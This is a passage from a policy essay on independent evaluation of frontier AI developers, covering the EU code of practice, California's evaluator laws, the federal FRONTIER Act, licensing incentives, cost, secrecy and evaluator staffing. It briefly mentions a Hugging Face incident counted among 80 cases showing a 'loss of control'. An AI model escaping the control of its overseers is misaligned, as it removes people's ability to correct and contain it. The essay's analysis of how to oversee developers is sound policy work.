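An auditor could confirm that a framework contains this description without testing any models. A developer that promised little might comply more easily than one that promised a lot. The audit usefully encourages auditors to look for broken promises, but it gives them much less reason to look for dangers that the framework omits. A yearly schedule suits policies and management, which change slowly, but is too slow for models, because a conclusion about a model can go out of date within weeks.

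The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a real search for flaws. It obliges companies that sign it to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act itself as a recommendation. Requiring evaluators to be qualified and independent restricts who may search, but it can't guarantee that an evaluator with three days and little to gain will search well.

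California and the federal FRONTIER Act take a different approach, which relies on independent verification organisations. The nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license these private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a framework for such organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Fathom helped draft it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed the California legislation, and OpenAI also supports the verification part of the federal bill.

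Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue will have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence helps counter this incentive because an evaluator can lose it. Suppose a licence is worth $2 million in future profit, the government withdraws it whenever it learns of a missed flaw, and the evaluator is otherwise indifferent between a finding and a null report. The formula for effort with a penalty for missed flaws then implies that the government would have to learn of about 14% of missed flaws for e to reach 5/9. If pleasing the developer makes a null report worth $200,000 more to the evaluator than a finding, the figure rises to about 24%.

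Those rates may be hard to reach when developers can quietly fix a flaw. The risk of losing a licence didn't stop Gujarat's pollution auditors from filing false readings. A register by itself has even less effect on effort, though a principal could use it to decide whose work to back-check. How well either California law works will depend on whether developers can choose the most lenient evaluator on the list and whether anyone repeats part of the evaluator's work. The same applies to the FRONTIER Act if it passes.

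### Cost, secrecy and scarce staff

Embedding evaluators costs little relative to the size of the companies involved. Charnock and colleagues point out that vetting outsiders and giving them laptops and desks overlaps with what a company already does for new employees. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce the cost further. Embedded evaluators might also prevent some expensive incidents, though nobody can yet say how many. OpenAI said that the incident at Hugging Face brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment can also produce evidence that a developer needs anyway. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to regularly summarize the risks from their internal use of AI.

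They argue that bringing evaluators on site can protect secrets better than giving them sensitive access over the internet, where an attacker could steal their credentials. Other fields already have suitable procedures. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems, and lawyers in patent cases read the other side's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. An evaluator bound by a strict enough cooling-off period might in some ways be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

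This handles leaks well but embarrassing findings less well. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order a developer to hand over an AI evaluator's report. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Developers' lawyers will be aware of the risk. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept it, because finding improprieties is part of the point. They also concede that a voluntary scheme exposes the companies that take part and shields those that don't, which seems to me a strong argument for making it compulsory.

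The answer on staffing is the least convincing. Charnock and colleagues hope that growing demand will increase the supply of evaluators over time, and they accept that evaluators may have to move people away from testing models before release. Money is no longer the main constraint for METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people, so teams of that size at all six companies that signed the accord would take 36.

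Large consultancies could supply more people quickly, but they also sell other services to the companies they would examine. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few evaluators, so disclosing and managing the ties is more realistic. Legislators who require audits faster than evaluators can train people will get plenty of reports, but many will be low-effort null reports from people who didn't know where to look.
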